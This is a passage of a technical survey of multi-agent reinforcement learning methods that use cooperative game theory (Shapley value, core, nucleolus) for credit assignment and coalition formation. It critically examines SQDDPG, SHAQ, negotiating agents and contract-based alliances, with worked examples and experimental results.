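Each agent in SQDDPG has two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the agent's policy. It always picks the same action in the same situation, except that random noise makes the agent try other actions while it learns. The critic estimates how much of the team's long-run reward the agent's actions will earn, and is needed only during training.

At every step, the program stores the state, all the actions, the team's reward and the next state, and it later trains the networks on batches drawn from these records. To estimate an agent's share in one record, it first draws a random order in which the agents might have joined the team.

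In Game 1, the jobs for robots A and B bring in 60 a day, those for A and C 40, and those for B and C 20. If the program is estimating C's share and draws the order B, C, A, then C joins B before A arrives. The program gives C's critic the state of the town and the actions of B and C, and masks A's action by replacing it with zeros. The critic then estimates what C adds to B, which is actually 20 a day if both work.

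The program does this for M sampled orders and averages the results:

Q_i(s, a_i) ≈ (1/M) Σ_k Φ_i(s, a_{C_k∪{i}}),

where Φ_i is the output of agent i's critic, C_k is the set of agents that come before i in the k-th order, and a_{C_k∪{i}} lists the actions of those agents and i. If the second sampled order is A, B, C, in which C adds 60, the average of the two samples is 40. Over all six orders it is 30, which is C's Shapley value. The critic estimates the marginal contribution directly because Wang and colleagues expected that learning the values of two coalitions and subtracting one from the other would be difficult and unstable.

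The program has no record of what any one agent earned, so it trains the critics on the sum of the shares. It reduces the loss

½ [ r + γ Σ_i Q_i(s′, a′_i) − Σ_i Q_i(s, a_i) ]²,

where r is the team's reward, s′ is the next state, a′_i is the action that agent i's policy would choose there, and γ is the discount factor. The loss is zero when the shares add up to the reward just received plus the discounted total of the shares in the next state. Finally, the program works out how a small change in each agent's action would change that agent's own share, and adjusts its actor to increase the share.

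### Coalitions that never act alone

Masking hides A's action from the critic but leaves A in the town. The state still includes A's position, and the stored reward still includes whatever A helped to earn that day. If A works every day during training, no record shows that B and C would earn only 20 without A. If A sometimes idles, the records include those days, but the mask hides which days they are. The critic can at best learn what B and C tend to earn while A behaves as usual.

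Zero can also be a valid action. If an action is a steering angle, zero means driving straight, so the critic cannot distinguish a car that drives straight from one that is outside the coalition.

Garrido-Merchán interprets a coalition's worth as the return the team obtains when every agent outside the coalition follows a default policy. An engineer can measure this in a simulator. If the default is idling, for example, the engineer can run B and C with A idle and see that they earn 20. The result depends on the default policy. At a road junction, a car that brakes by default may block the crossing for everyone else, whereas a car that drives off leaves it clear.

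These measurements also take time. An exact Shapley value for one of twenty agents averages 524,288 marginal contributions, while a difference reward uses only one. Sampling some of the orders reduces the work, but the simulator still has to run coalitions the team would never use. SQDDPG avoids these extra runs by reusing existing records.

In the extended convex game, a coalition's worth is the most it could earn if its members used the best policies, and neither method measures this. If three robots have always trained together, two of them may work badly as a pair, and a default-policy run would then understate what the pair could learn to do.

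### What the loss leaves open

Even if masking worked perfectly, the loss would constrain only the sum of the shares. Suppose the program averages over all the orders, and the critics credit A with everything from the jobs for AB and AC, B with everything from the jobs for BC, and C with nothing. The shares add up to the team's takings whichever robots work, so the loss is zero. But C's share is 0 whether it works or idles, so nothing trains its actor to choose work. The true Shapley values (50, 40, 30) also make the loss zero, so the loss doesn't favour them over this split.

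With few samples, training can even push the critics away from true marginal contributions. The published pseudocode draws coalitions separately for each agent. In Game 1, the true contributions are 100, 80 and 60, a total of 240, if each robot draws an order in which it comes last, and they total 0 if each draws an order in which it comes first. The total averages 120, but with one sample per robot it is typically off by about 59, and the loss penalises every such error. Critics that ignore the coalition and always output 50, 40 and 30, or 40 each, would have no such error. Using the same order for all agents would avoid this problem, because the contributions in any single order add up to 120.

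Wang acknowledges in his thesis that because each critic directly estimates differences between coalition worths, the estimates may not correspond to any consistent set of worths, and the shares may then be neither efficient nor fair. His algorithm, SMFPPO, instead uses a single network to estimate the worth of any coalition, and subtracts one estimate from another to get each agent's contribution. For any one order in which agents join, the intermediate worths cancel, so the contributions add up to the network's estimate for the whole team. But SMFPPO still trains this network only on the whole team's reward, so although its estimates for smaller coalitions are consistent with one another, no observation of a smaller coalition corrects them.

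### The SQDDPG experiments

Wang and colleagues compared SQDDPG with four other methods. In two of them, independent DDPG and independent A2C, each agent learns from its own observations with its own critic. MADDPG gives each agent a critic that takes every agent's observations and actions as input and estimates the team's reward. COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, compares the team's expected return, for each agent, with the average expected return over the actions that agent might have taken.

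In Cooperative Navigation, the task with three agents and three targets, the team's reward at each step was minus the sum of the distances from each target to the nearest agent, with a further penalty of 1 for a collision. SQDDPG learned faster than the other methods, and faster still with more sampled orders. Wang and colleagues expected all the others except independent A2C to reach a similar level with more training. SQDDPG ended up almost as good with one sampled order as with several, and Wang and colleagues used one in the other two tasks to save computation. Drawing coalitions separately causes the largest errors when there is only one sample.

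In Prey-and-Predator, the reward was minus the distance from the prey to the nearest of the three predators, plus 10 for a capture. SQDDPG again learned fastest and eventually needed about 25 turns to catch the prey. Wang and colleagues also tested whether SQDDPG gave more credit to predators closer to the prey. Over 1,000 sampled steps, the correlation between a predator's credit and the inverse of its distance was 0.32 for SQDDPG, 0.13 for COMA, 0.05 for independent A2C and about 0.01 for the other two algorithms.

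They conclude from this that SQDDPG's credit is fair. A correlation of 0.32 means that closeness accounts for about a tenth of the variation in credit. Closeness is also only a rough stand-in for the Shapley value, since the reward at each step depends on the nearest predator alone. Three predators can form only seven coalitions, so they could have run each coalition in the simulator and compared the credits with Shapley values calculated from the results.

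In the third task, Traffic Junction, cars followed fixed routes through crossings and could only accelerate or brake. Each car saw only the squares next to it. The team lost 10 points for a collision and a little for every step a car spent on the road. The table gives the percentage of test episodes without a collision.

| Version | Most cars at once | Independent A2C | Independent DDPG | COMA | MADDPG | SQDDPG |
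|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 65.01 | 93.08 | 93.01 | 93.72 | 93.26 |
| Medium | 10 | 67.51 | 84.16 | 82.48 | 87.92 | 88.98 |
| Hard | 20 | 60.89 | 64.99 | 85.33 | 84.21 | 87.04 |

SQDDPG came second on the easy version and first on the other two, but its lead was small. On the medium version it was 1.1 percentage points ahead of MADDPG, and on the hard version it was 1.7 points ahead of COMA and 2.8 ahead of MADDPG. If each figure comes from 1,000 test episodes, as the description suggests, sampling error alone gives the difference between two figures a standard error of about 1.5 points. Variation between training runs would add to this, but Wang and colleagues do not report its size.

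On the hard version, the large gap is between the two independent learners, at 61% and 65%, and the three methods whose critics see the whole team, at 84% to 87%. MADDPG is in the second group, although in theory it gives every agent identical credit. Most of the benefit in this task therefore seems to come from training with information about the whole team, and Shapley credit adds one or two percentage points at most.

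### The Markov Shapley value

For SHAQ, Wang and colleagues defined a Shapley value for each state of a Markov game. The marginal contribution of agent i to a coalition C in state s is

Φ_i(s | C) = max V(s, C∪{i}) − max V(s, C),

where V is a coalition's long-run reward and the members of C choose the best policies they can. Agent i keeps its own policy, so the formula measures how much that policy adds when the others make the best of it. The Markov Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all joining orders. In Game 1, C's value is 30 for each day if it works and 0 if it idles.

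The theory assumes that an agent follows the same policy in every coalition it might join, and that this policy is best for the agent in all of them. This is plausible if each robot chooses only between working and idling. The assumption fails if A must decide where to wait for a partner, because A should go to one part of town when it works with B and to another when it works with C.

Ordinary Q-learning is based on the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state on. Wang and colleagues divide this total among the agents, which gives what they call the Shapley-Bellman equation:

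Q_i(s, a_i) = w_i(s, a_i) E[ r + γ Σ_j max Q_j(s′, a_j) ] − b_i(s).

The positive weight w_i determines agent i's share of the total. The term b_i lets an agent that contributes nothing have a value of zero while the rest of the team has a positive value.

They proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the optimal values if, in every state, the agents' largest weights add up to less than 1/γ. Each round multiplies errors in the next state's estimates by γ and by the weights, so the errors shrink under this condition. In the experiments γ was 0.99, so the largest weights had to add up to less than about 1.01.

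The left side of the equation depends only on agent i's action, but the expected value on the right depends on every agent's action. With two or more agents, the equation can therefore hold for every combination of actions only if the team's value does not depend on the actions at all. The practical algorithm avoids this restriction because its weights also depend on the other agents' estimated values, but this means the convergence proof does not strictly cover the algorithm.

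### The SHAQ learning rule

SHAQ adjusts its estimates to reduce the square of

r + γ Σ_i max Q_i(s′, a_i) − Σ_i δ_i Q_i(s, a_i).

The factor δ_i is 1 if agent i chose the action it currently values most. Otherwise a neural network sets it to a number of at least 1, which keeps the weights small enough to meet the convergence condition. Coalitions affect the calculation only through this network. The program samples ten joining orders, averages the estimated values of the agents that come before i in each, and feeds that average and agent i's own value into the network. SHAQ avoids SQDDPG's main difficulty because it never estimates what a coalition could earn by itself, but those estimates are what made SQDDPG's credit a Shapley value.

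If δ_i is always 1, SHAQ becomes VDN (value-decomposition networks), a simpler method that Peter Sunehag and colleagues published in 2018. VDN estimates the team's value as the sum of one value per agent and does not use coalitions.

In a payoff table that Garrido-Merchán uses for another purpose, two agents earn 8 if both try to capture a prey, lose 12 if only one tries, and earn 0 if both wait. No plain sum of the agents' values fits these payoffs. The closest one predicts 0, −4 and −8, each off by 8. Trying to capture is better than waiting only if the other agent tries more than 37.5% of the time, so two agents that rarely try can both learn to wait. SHAQ's extra factor can bring it much closer to the payoffs in principle. If capturing has a value of 4 and waiting −0.1, and the factor for a waiting agent is 160 when its partner captures and 1 when its partner also waits, the totals are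 8, −12 and −0.2.

### Equal shares at the optimum

SHAQ gives equal shares when every agent acts optimally because of the weights it uses. The agents' best values must add up to the team's best value, so their weights at the best actions must add up to 1. SHAQ sets each of these weights to 1/n. In Game 1, weights of 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12 would also add up to 1 but would give the robots their Shapley values instead of 40 each. SHAQ's credit at the optimum therefore differs from the Markov Shapley value that the same paper defines.

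An agent that contributes nothing also receives an equal share. The term b_i should prevent this, but the paper requires that no b_i be negative, that every weight be positive, and that the sum of b_i/w_i be zero, so every b_i must be zero and the term has no effect. If the town's only job is worth 60 and needs just A and B, SHAQ's rule gives C 20, although C's Shapley value is zero.

SHAQ thus keeps the equal credit criticized in the 2019 paper, except when an agent makes a mistake. That adjustment may be enough for training, because an agent learns from the difference in value between its own actions, which can be correct even if its total share is not. But equal credit removes the fairness argument for Shapley credit. It also makes SHAQ unsuitable for dividing real income among agents with different owners, because some of them might earn more by leaving.

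### The SHAQ experiments

Wang and colleagues first tested SHAQ on a larger Predator-Prey task, in which eight predators hunted eight randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid. Two predators that captured a prey together earned the team a reward of 10, and a predator that tried to capture one alone incurred a penalty. SHAQ learned the task at every penalty they tried, and VDN also did well. QMIX and QPLEX, two more elaborate methods, did clearly worse when the penalty was 2, and COMA failed.

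SHAQ assigned values of 4.29 and 4.06 to two predators that were capturing a prey together. Two that stood next to a prey without trying to capture it had values of 3.29 and 3.12, and two that were far from any prey had 2.47 and 2.84. This order is sensible, but the values come from two snapshots of the game.

The second test used eleven battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which is based on a video game. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The battles range from eight marines against eight to six zealots, a stronger unit, against 24 zerglings. Wang and colleagues trained each method five times on every battle, for 2 million steps on the easy and hard battles and 5 million on the very hard ones. They compared median win rates, which they show only as graphs. SHAQ did best in five of the six hard and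 very hard battles in their main comparison. A weighted version of QMIX beat it in the other, which had six hydralisks against eight enemies.

The comparison was not quite even. The other methods used settings from earlier papers, while the network that sets SHAQ's extra factor used a learning rate chosen for each battle, from 0.002 with two agents to 0.0001 with ten. Wang and colleagues offer a rule for choosing this rate from the number of agents, but they fitted it to results from the same battles.

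In the battle of five marines against six, the learned factor settled at about 1.10, so SHAQ ended up close to VDN, where the factor is 1. Fixing the factor near 1.10 from the start worked less well than learning it, which suggests that the benefit came from how the factor varied during training.

SQDDPG did much worse in StarCraft. Of the three battles on which Wang and colleagues compared the two algorithms, SQDDPG learned only the simplest, three marines against three. They think this is most likely because it needs too much data to learn about all the different orders of agents. In SQDDPG's critic, agent A followed by agent B is a different input from B followed by A, even though the coalition is the same.

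The credit values from StarCraft are weaker evidence for SHAQ's theory than they first appear. With trained policies, SHAQ, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX all gave the three marines nearly equal values. Wang and colleagues present SHAQ's result as confirmation of their theory, but the marines are the same kind of unit, so an equal split would be unsurprising under almost any rule. In a harder battle with two kinds of unit, only SHAQ's values remained equal, as its rule requires. When one unit fled from that battle, SHAQ gave it a value near zero. VDN also gave an idle unit a value near zero, which Wang and colleagues call a coincidence.

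### Later comparisons

*NA²Q* (2023) writes VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and SHAQ as cases of one general formula, in which the team's value is a weighted combination of individual values. The methods differ in how they set the weights, and the paper describes VDN as giving equal credit. In this formulation, the Shapley value motivates SHAQ's choice of weights, and experiments are needed to determine whether that choice is better than the others.

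Later results are mixed. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared SHAQ with several older methods and a new one that divides rewards by the nucleolus. With five marines against six, SHAQ was the second fastest to learn and won about 70% of its battles, while the new method approached 100%. In another task, SHAQ levelled off at about 45%, with large differences between runs, while plain VDN reached about 85%. In a third, SHAQ learned the slowest and never exceeded 60%. The paper promotes a competing method, and SHAQ is sensitive to the learning rate of its extra network, so better settings might have narrowed the gaps. Still, VDN's 40-point lead is hard to reconcile with the 2021 result that SHAQ almost always did best.

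Wang has since moved away from calculating marginal contributions, and in a 2026 paper he and his colleagues derive a learning rule from the Shapley axioms instead of the explicit formula for the Shapley value.

None of these comparisons shows which coalitions should form. SQDDPG and SHAQ both assume that all agents belong to the grand coalition throughout, and they use smaller coalitions only to calculate credit. In the SHAQ paper, Wang and colleagues write that dropping the merging condition would allow coalitions to compete as well as cooperate. They warn that the Markov Shapley value might then no longer be stable and that learning would converge less easily. They left to future work the problem of forming coalitions during learning while also assigning credit within them.

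## Agents that negotiate their own teams, 2020 to 2023

SQDDPG and SHAQ assign credit within a team that an engineer has already put together. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind began training agents that choose their own partners and bargain over their shares. No oracle sorts these agents into coalitions, and each one learns only from its own reward, as in non-cooperative theory. The researchers then compared the agents' average earnings with the Shapley value, a benchmark from cooperative theory.

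### The Nash program

In 1953 John Nash proposed deriving the solutions of cooperative game theory from non-cooperative bargaining. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, surveys the work that followed. An economist starts with a solution such as the Shapley value, writes rules for who may make offers and who may refuse them, and proves that self-interested players end up with that solution. The program includes Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, which leads to the Shapley value, and Perry and Reny's, which leads to the core. In a later survey, Serrano reports that economists have also found procedures for the nucleolus and the bargaining set. There is still no procedure for von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, apart from an early suggestion by Harsanyi.

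Many of these procedures choose proposers at random. In a 1996 version by Akira Okada, the chosen agent proposes a coalition and a division of its worth. If every member accepts, the coalition forms. Otherwise a new proposer is drawn, and the delay multiplies all payoffs by a discount factor δ.

Each robot's share depends on its chance of being drawn to propose. In Game 1, the three robots earn 120 together. Suppose δ is 0.9, each robot is equally likely to propose, and all expect 40 from the next round. A proposer then has to offer the other two 36 each and keeps 48, so each robot averages (48 + 36 + 36)/3 = 40, as expected. If A, B and C instead propose with probabilities 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, the same calculation gives average payments of 50, 40 and 30. For example, A keeps 120 − 36 − 27 = 57 when it proposes and receives 45 otherwise, which averages 50.

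*Noncooperative selection of the core* (2002) proves that for every division in the core, there is a random-proposer game whose only stationary equilibrium (one in which agents ignore past offers) gives the agents that division on average. A designer can therefore choose the division indirectly by setting the bargaining rules.

Players who can pay each other may still fail to form the best coalition. Lee (2013), in *Bargaining and Buyout*, studies players who choose their partners and buy out those partners' rights with upfront payments. If some coalition smaller than the grand coalition has a positive worth and some player adds value to the grand coalition, no stationary equilibrium is efficient for a range of discount factors.

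These results concern players who already know their best strategies. Experiments can test whether programs that learn by trial and error would reach the same agreements.

### Learning to form a winning team

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained groups of five agents on weighted voting games. Each agent has a weight, and a team wins a fixed reward if its members' weights add up to at least 15. The weights came from a normal distribution with a mean of 6, so three agents were usually enough. Only one team can win, and agents outside it receive nothing.

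In the first environment, Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent names a winning team and divides r among its members in whole units. If all of them accept, the game ends and they receive those amounts. If anyone refuses, the game ends with a fixed probability and nobody receives anything; otherwise, a new proposer is drawn. All agents can see all the weights, so unlike Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's agents, they have no hidden abilities to discover.

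Each agent had its own neural network and learned with a method related to Q-learning. The agents played 500,000 training games with 150 different sets of weights, and Bachrach and colleagues then tested them on 50 new sets.

Bachrach and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned to negotiate well by replacing one of the five with one of two hand-written bots. The first bot picks a winning team at random from those that include it and offers each member a share in proportion to its weight. The second uses Shapley values instead of weights. Each bot is more likely to accept an offer the further it exceeds the share its own rule would give it.

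| Agent | Average share of r |
|---|---|
| Learner in a group of five learners | 0.203 |
| Bot that divides by weight | 0.178 |
| Bot that divides by Shapley value | 0.185 |

The learner's figure is slightly too high to be an average over all five agents, since five agents that divide r can average at most 0.2. The bots still fall short of 0.2, but they are weak opponents. If all five weights were 6, five of the eleven winning teams that include a given bot would contain at least one unnecessary member, who would still take a share. The bots also refuse half of the offers that exactly match the share they calculate as fair. Bachrach and colleagues say that better-tuned bots might do better, and claim only that the learners negotiate sensibly. The advantage of learning is that nobody has to write a new bot when the negotiation rules change.

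For 20 sets of weights, Bachrach and colleagues plotted each agent's average share against its Shapley value, and most points lay close to the line where the two are equal. The match was worse when some agents had much more power than others. Strong agents earned more than weak ones, but by less than the difference in their Shapley values. The match improved when the researchers drew more similar weights. This is weak evidence for the Shapley value in particular, because most agents then had a Shapley value near 0.2, and any rule that treats similar agents alike would give them about a fifth.

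The agreement also holds only on average over many games. In a single game, three agents might take a third of the reward each while the other two get nothing. The core is empty unless some agent belongs to every winning team, which almost never happens with these weights. As in Game 3, some group could nearly always do better by making a different deal. The learners' deals last because the game ends as soon as a team accepts.

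Bachrach and colleagues investigated why the learned shares were too equal. A small neural network trained directly on examples could predict Shapley values accurately, which showed that a network could represent the function. The shares remained too equal even when the negotiating agents received everyone's Shapley values as an extra input. The researchers suggest that the agents either failed to find strong strategies or settled on a different outcome because they were all changing at once.

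The negotiation rules could also explain a difference, so Bachrach and colleagues calculated a Nash equilibrium for a version with a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, an agent accepts one unit because refusing would leave it with nothing. The proposer therefore picks the winning team with the fewest partners, gives each partner one unit and keeps the rest. Each agent's average earnings in that round determine how much it demands in the round before, and the calculation repeats back to the first round.

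In one example, two agents have weight 0.4, three have weight 0.2, and a team needs a total weight of 1. At equilibrium with ten rounds, each strong agent gets 31.5% of the reward and each weak one gets 12.4%, while their Shapley values are 30% and 13.3%. The equilibrium is slightly less equal than the Shapley value here, so the rules alone would not explain why the learners' shares were more equal.

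### When position changes the bargain

In the second environment, Team Patches, the agents move around a 15-by-15 grid with coloured patches. Each agent sets the share it demands, and agents that stand on the same patch form a possible team. The game ends when the agents on some patch have enough total weight and their demands add up to no more than the reward, r. For example, with a reward of 7, agents with weights 7 and 8 can win by demanding 3 and 4. If no team succeeds within 100 steps, all agents get nothing.

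The average shares were again close to the Shapley values, although the agents now had to find partners by moving and could not make direct offers. Bachrach and colleagues could not calculate an equilibrium for this environment, but they could still use cooperative theory to predict the shares.

The researchers then varied the strongest agent's starting position. When it started next to a patch, it could begin negotiating before the others and took a larger share. Its share fell sharply as they moved its start up to ten squares away, because the weaker agents had time to form a team without it. The weights, and therefore the characteristic function and Shapley values, were the same throughout. To predict the effect, a modeller would have to include travel time in the worth of each coalition or analyse the negotiation itself.

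### Alliances in zero-sum games

In both of these environments, the program pays out the agreed shares automatically, so no agent can break a promise. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) tested agents without this guarantee. Their games have a fixed total payoff, so an alliance can gain only at an outsider's expense. These games are the most direct test from this period of Wang and colleagues' claim that non-cooperative reward design extends badly to competing coalitions.

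Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma by fixing one player's behaviour and looking at the game that remains between the other two. Those two face a dilemma if they would both gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to exploit the other or afraid of being exploited. The researchers generated 1,000 random three-player games in which all players are in the same position and choose between two actions, and found an alliance dilemma in 54% of them. In 12% of the games with a dilemma, cooperating was also better for the pair than taking turns to exploit each other.

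One of their examples is a three-player game called Matching. If all three players choose the same action, they get 1/3 each. Otherwise, the player whose action differs gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose player C always chooses 0. If A and B both choose 1, they get 1/2 each. But if only A switches to 1, A gets nothing, and if B has already switched, A gets 1/2 whichever action it chooses. Choosing 0 is therefore never worse for A and sometimes better. In simulations, A and B both learned to choose 0 and got 1/3 each, unless they started out cooperating.

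The main experiments used a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. When all players have used up their own chips, whoever holds the most chips wins a reward of 1, split equally if players tie for first place.

If everyone discards, all three finish with nothing and get 1/3 each. If A and B give each other their chips, they finish with five chips each and get 1/2 each, while C gets nothing. C cannot stop them, because giving its chips to one of them would only decide which of the two wins. So any pair can secure the whole prize of 1, all three together get the same total, and a single player can secure nothing. This is Game 3 with a prize of 1 instead of 60. Its core is empty, so it lacks the stability guarantee that Wang and colleagues wanted from cooperative theory.

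Three ordinary learners, each trained on its own reward, quickly learned to discard everything. Discarding is an equilibrium because a gift helps a rival and nothing obliges the rival to return it. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a bot that copied the first player's gifts, that player learned to give and the two shared the prize. Learners trained only with each other did not develop this reciprocity.

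The researchers then let agents make contracts. At each step, an agent can name a partner, the action it wants from that partner and the action it promises in return. If two agents submit matching offers, the program allows them only the promised actions. Two agents that could make contracts consistently beat a third that couldn't, and got 1/2 each. When all three could make contracts, they discarded less and signed more contracts as training went on, and agents that signed more contracts tended to collect more chips. Their rewards kept fluctuating as they competed to be in the winning pair, which fits a game with an empty core.

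In the last experiment, agents could break a contract but lost one point if they had not carried it out within six steps. Early in training, the agents acted almost at random and often broke contracts, so they would have learned never to sign any. To prevent this, they were pushed to propose a randomly chosen contract with probability at least 0.5. The agents first signed contracts to discard their chips, then discovered that exchanging them was better. They formed alliances but gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts, probably because some agents still broke their contracts.

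Self-interested learners may fail to form profitable coalitions, as Wang and colleagues said. Hughes and colleagues solved this problem by letting agents make promises that their partners could rely on. Each agent still maximised its own reward, and they did not divide a team's reward according to the Shapley value or any other cooperative solution. Cooperative theory assumes such promises, and a designer who uses non-cooperative learning can supply them by adding contracts to the environment.

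These contracts cover only two agents and specific actions. Hughes and colleagues expect that a game with more complicated behaviour would need contracts about broader goals, and that the number of possible alliances would grow very quickly with more players.

### Delivery companies that share their routes

A coalition's worth is easy to calculate in the voting and gifting games, but for delivery companies even one coalition's worth can be hard to calculate. Companies can save fuel by serving each other's customers, but finding the savings requires planning the best routes for their combined deliveries. Six companies can form 57 coalitions of two or more, each with its own routing problem.

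Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to negotiate without being told what each coalition was worth. Each of three companies has a depot and three customers, and every agent sees all the locations. A randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition, and the others accept or refuse, for up to ten rounds. The researchers fixed in advance that members split the savings equally.

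The agents proposed the correct coalition 79% of the time, where "correct" means the one that would give the proposer the most under an equal split. On average, the coalition they proposed was worth 4.2% less than the correct one. They did better than a bot that always proposed the grand coalition and accepted every offer.

After training, the agents needed 0.018 seconds per case, 62% less than the 0.047 seconds needed to calculate the worth of every coalition exactly. A single training run took 31.5 hours, so the agents would have to settle nearly four million cases of this size to recover that time. The argument for learning depends on larger problems, where exact calculation soon becomes impractical, but Mak and colleagues tested only three companies.

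The equal split also affects which coalition counts as correct. In one of their examples, companies 1 and 2 save 0.76 together, 1 and 3 save 0.24, 2 and 3 save 0.01, and all three save 0.88. With equal splits, companies 1 and 2 prefer to work as a pair, because each gets 0.38 instead of 0.29. This loses the 0.12 that company 3 would add. The Shapley value, about (0.46, 0.34, 0.08), lies in the game's core, so an unequal division could keep all three companies together.

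Mak and colleagues justified equal splits with Okada's 1996 analysis, in which patient players split the grand coalition's worth equally. That result holds only if no smaller coalition is worth more per member, and this example doesn't meet that condition. If the companies could choose any division, their bargaining game would have an equilibrium in which very patient players almost always form the coalition of all three, and companies 1, 2 and 3 receive about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.12. Companies 1 and 2 would still get as much as they would as a pair, and company 3 would get what it adds.

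This fits a general result in Okada's *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games* (2012). If at least one "central" player belongs to every coalition that forms in equilibrium, the loss from forming the wrong coalition disappears as players become more patient. In the example, companies 1 and 2 are both central.

In *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023) let the agents propose how to divide the gains as well as which coalition to form. They report that the agreed payments correlated well with the Shapley value and that run time fell by 88%. The three companies could see all of one another's deliveries, but real companies might hide or invent deliveries to get better terms. Mak and colleagues left this problem to future work.

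### A procedure that settles in the core

None of these experiments guarantees that the agents reach a stable agreement. Hamed and Shamma (2023), in *Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games*, prove such a guarantee for agents that follow a much simpler rule, without neural networks. Each agent remembers its current coalition and its aspiration, the payment it demands. At every step, a randomly chosen agent picks a random set of partners and asks what they demand. If the proposed coalition's worth covers everyone's demands plus a small raise for the proposer, the coalition forms, the proposer gets its raise, and any coalitions that lose members break up. Otherwise, a proposer without a coalition lowers its demand by the same amount, but never below what it could earn alone.

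In Game 2, A owns the van and either B or C can do the loading. Suppose A and B work together and demand 30 each, C also demands 30, and demands change by 10 at a time. C cannot join A, because their demands of 30 each plus a raise of 10 add up to 70, more than the 60 available. C lowers its demand to 20, which lets it replace B and go back to demanding 30. B then has to lower its demand to 20, and A can take B back while raising its own demand to 40. As the loaders keep undercutting each other, A's demand can rise to 60, which gives the only core division, (60, 0, 0).

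In Game 3, where B and C can also work together without A, the undercutting never ends.

Hamed and Shamma proved that this difference is general. The process reaches a core division with probability one and then stops if the game has a core, and otherwise never settles. They proved convergence by showing that some finite series of proposals leads to the core from any situation. Each such series has a positive chance of occurring, so one eventually will. The core here includes a coalition structure, as in Aumann and Drèze's model, so the result also covers games in which the grand coalition is not the best arrangement.

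The proof assumes that an agent knows or can calculate the worth of any coalition it proposes, and that this worth does not depend on how outsiders group themselves. The steps must be fine enough to express all the worths and at least one core division. Agents must report their demands honestly and join whenever a proposal meets those demands, even if they gain nothing by moving. The theorem does not limit how long the process takes.

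In simulations, Hamed and Shamma placed ten agents and twenty tasks on a grid. Agents had different skills, each task required certain skills, and travel reduced a task's value. Only about half of the randomly generated games had a nonempty core. In the others, the agents could still have a feasible arrangement close to the maximum total value when the researchers stopped the process. Losing some of the messages that told agents their coalition had broken up sped up early progress, because agents that missed them did not lower their demands, but it removed the guarantee of convergence.

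### Payments that stabilise a vote

Even when one decision applies to all agents, they can use payments to agree on the option with the highest total benefit. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, January 2026) studies agents that sign contracts before a vote, each promising a payment if a particular option wins. Under the consensus rule, an option wins only if every agent ranks it first, and otherwise a default option takes effect.

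In Kavner's example, five agents choose between a new plan and the default.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| New plan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| New plan after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Without payments, agents 1, 3 and 4 reject the plan. Agent 5 can promise them 2, 1 and 1 if the plan wins, so that it leaves nobody worse off. Kavner proves that under consensus there is always a set of contracts and votes that leads to the option with the highest total, and that no group of agents could gain by changing it. An algorithm finds the payments in time proportional to the number of agents times the number of options. The agents in this model do not learn.

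In non-cooperative terms, the result is a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group can gain by changing its actions together. In cooperative terms, the core is never empty, because under consensus everyone outside a group has a veto, so any group smaller than the whole can secure only its default payoffs. Smaller groups have more power under majority rule, and three agents voting on how to divide 60 would be playing Game 3 again. For voting rules other than consensus, Kavner derives only a necessary condition for a group to overturn the decision.

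A stable outcome, again, need not be fair. In the example, agent 5 keeps all 4 units of the gain, because it could cut any offer above what the others need and still win their votes. Kavner acknowledges that real agents might refuse a small gain when another agent gets a much larger one, but the model does not include such refusals.

Kavner says the agreements need no central enforcement, but the model assumes that the contracts hold after the vote. If agent 5 could win the vote and then keep its 4 units, agents 1, 3 and 4 would have no reason to trust its offer. They would vote for the default, and the group would lose the extra 4 units, just as the learners in Gifting lost the benefits of exchange when they had no contracts. Transferable payoffs make profitable agreements possible in both cooperative and non-cooperative models, but agents can rely on those agreements only if something enforces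 the payments or the promised actions.

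## Several teams, stable shares and uncontrolled members, 2024 to 2026

Contracts matter less when one engineer trains all the agents, because no agent can leave with the earnings. Earlier methods for this setting, SQDDPG and SHAQ, assumed one team with fixed members and based each agent's credit on the Shapley value. Between 2024 and 2026, alongside the work on negotiation, researchers let the team split into groups, tried the nucleolus and the core in place of the Shapley value, and added teammates that the engineer does not control.

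### A coalition for each subtask

In *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yugu Li and colleagues object that earlier methods treat all agents as one grand coalition with one task. Work such as fire rescue needs smaller groups that do different jobs at the same time. Li and colleagues argue that the usual credit rules give agents no reason to form these groups, so they search through more combinations of actions and learn more slowly.

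The model splits the task into subtasks, the smallest pieces of work that earn a reward. Each subtask has a list of actions that contribute to it, and the agents that choose those actions form its coalition without negotiating. In StarCraft, for example, units that attack the same enemy form a coalition. All agents start in the grand coalition, separate as they take up subtasks, and come together again afterwards.

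All the coalitions work towards one total reward, and each agent's credit is a share of that total. The coalitions divide the labour rather than compete, so the algorithm does not test the 2019 claim about rival coalitions. Credit can also pass from one coalition to another, whereas in Aumann and Drèze's model each coalition divides exactly what it earns among its members.

The algorithm uses one set of networks to estimate each agent's credit, Q_i, and another network to estimate V(s, a_C), the long-run reward that coalition C could earn. The excess of C is the highest such estimate minus its members' credits:

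e(C) = max V(s, a_C) − Σ_{i∈C} Q_i(s, a_i).

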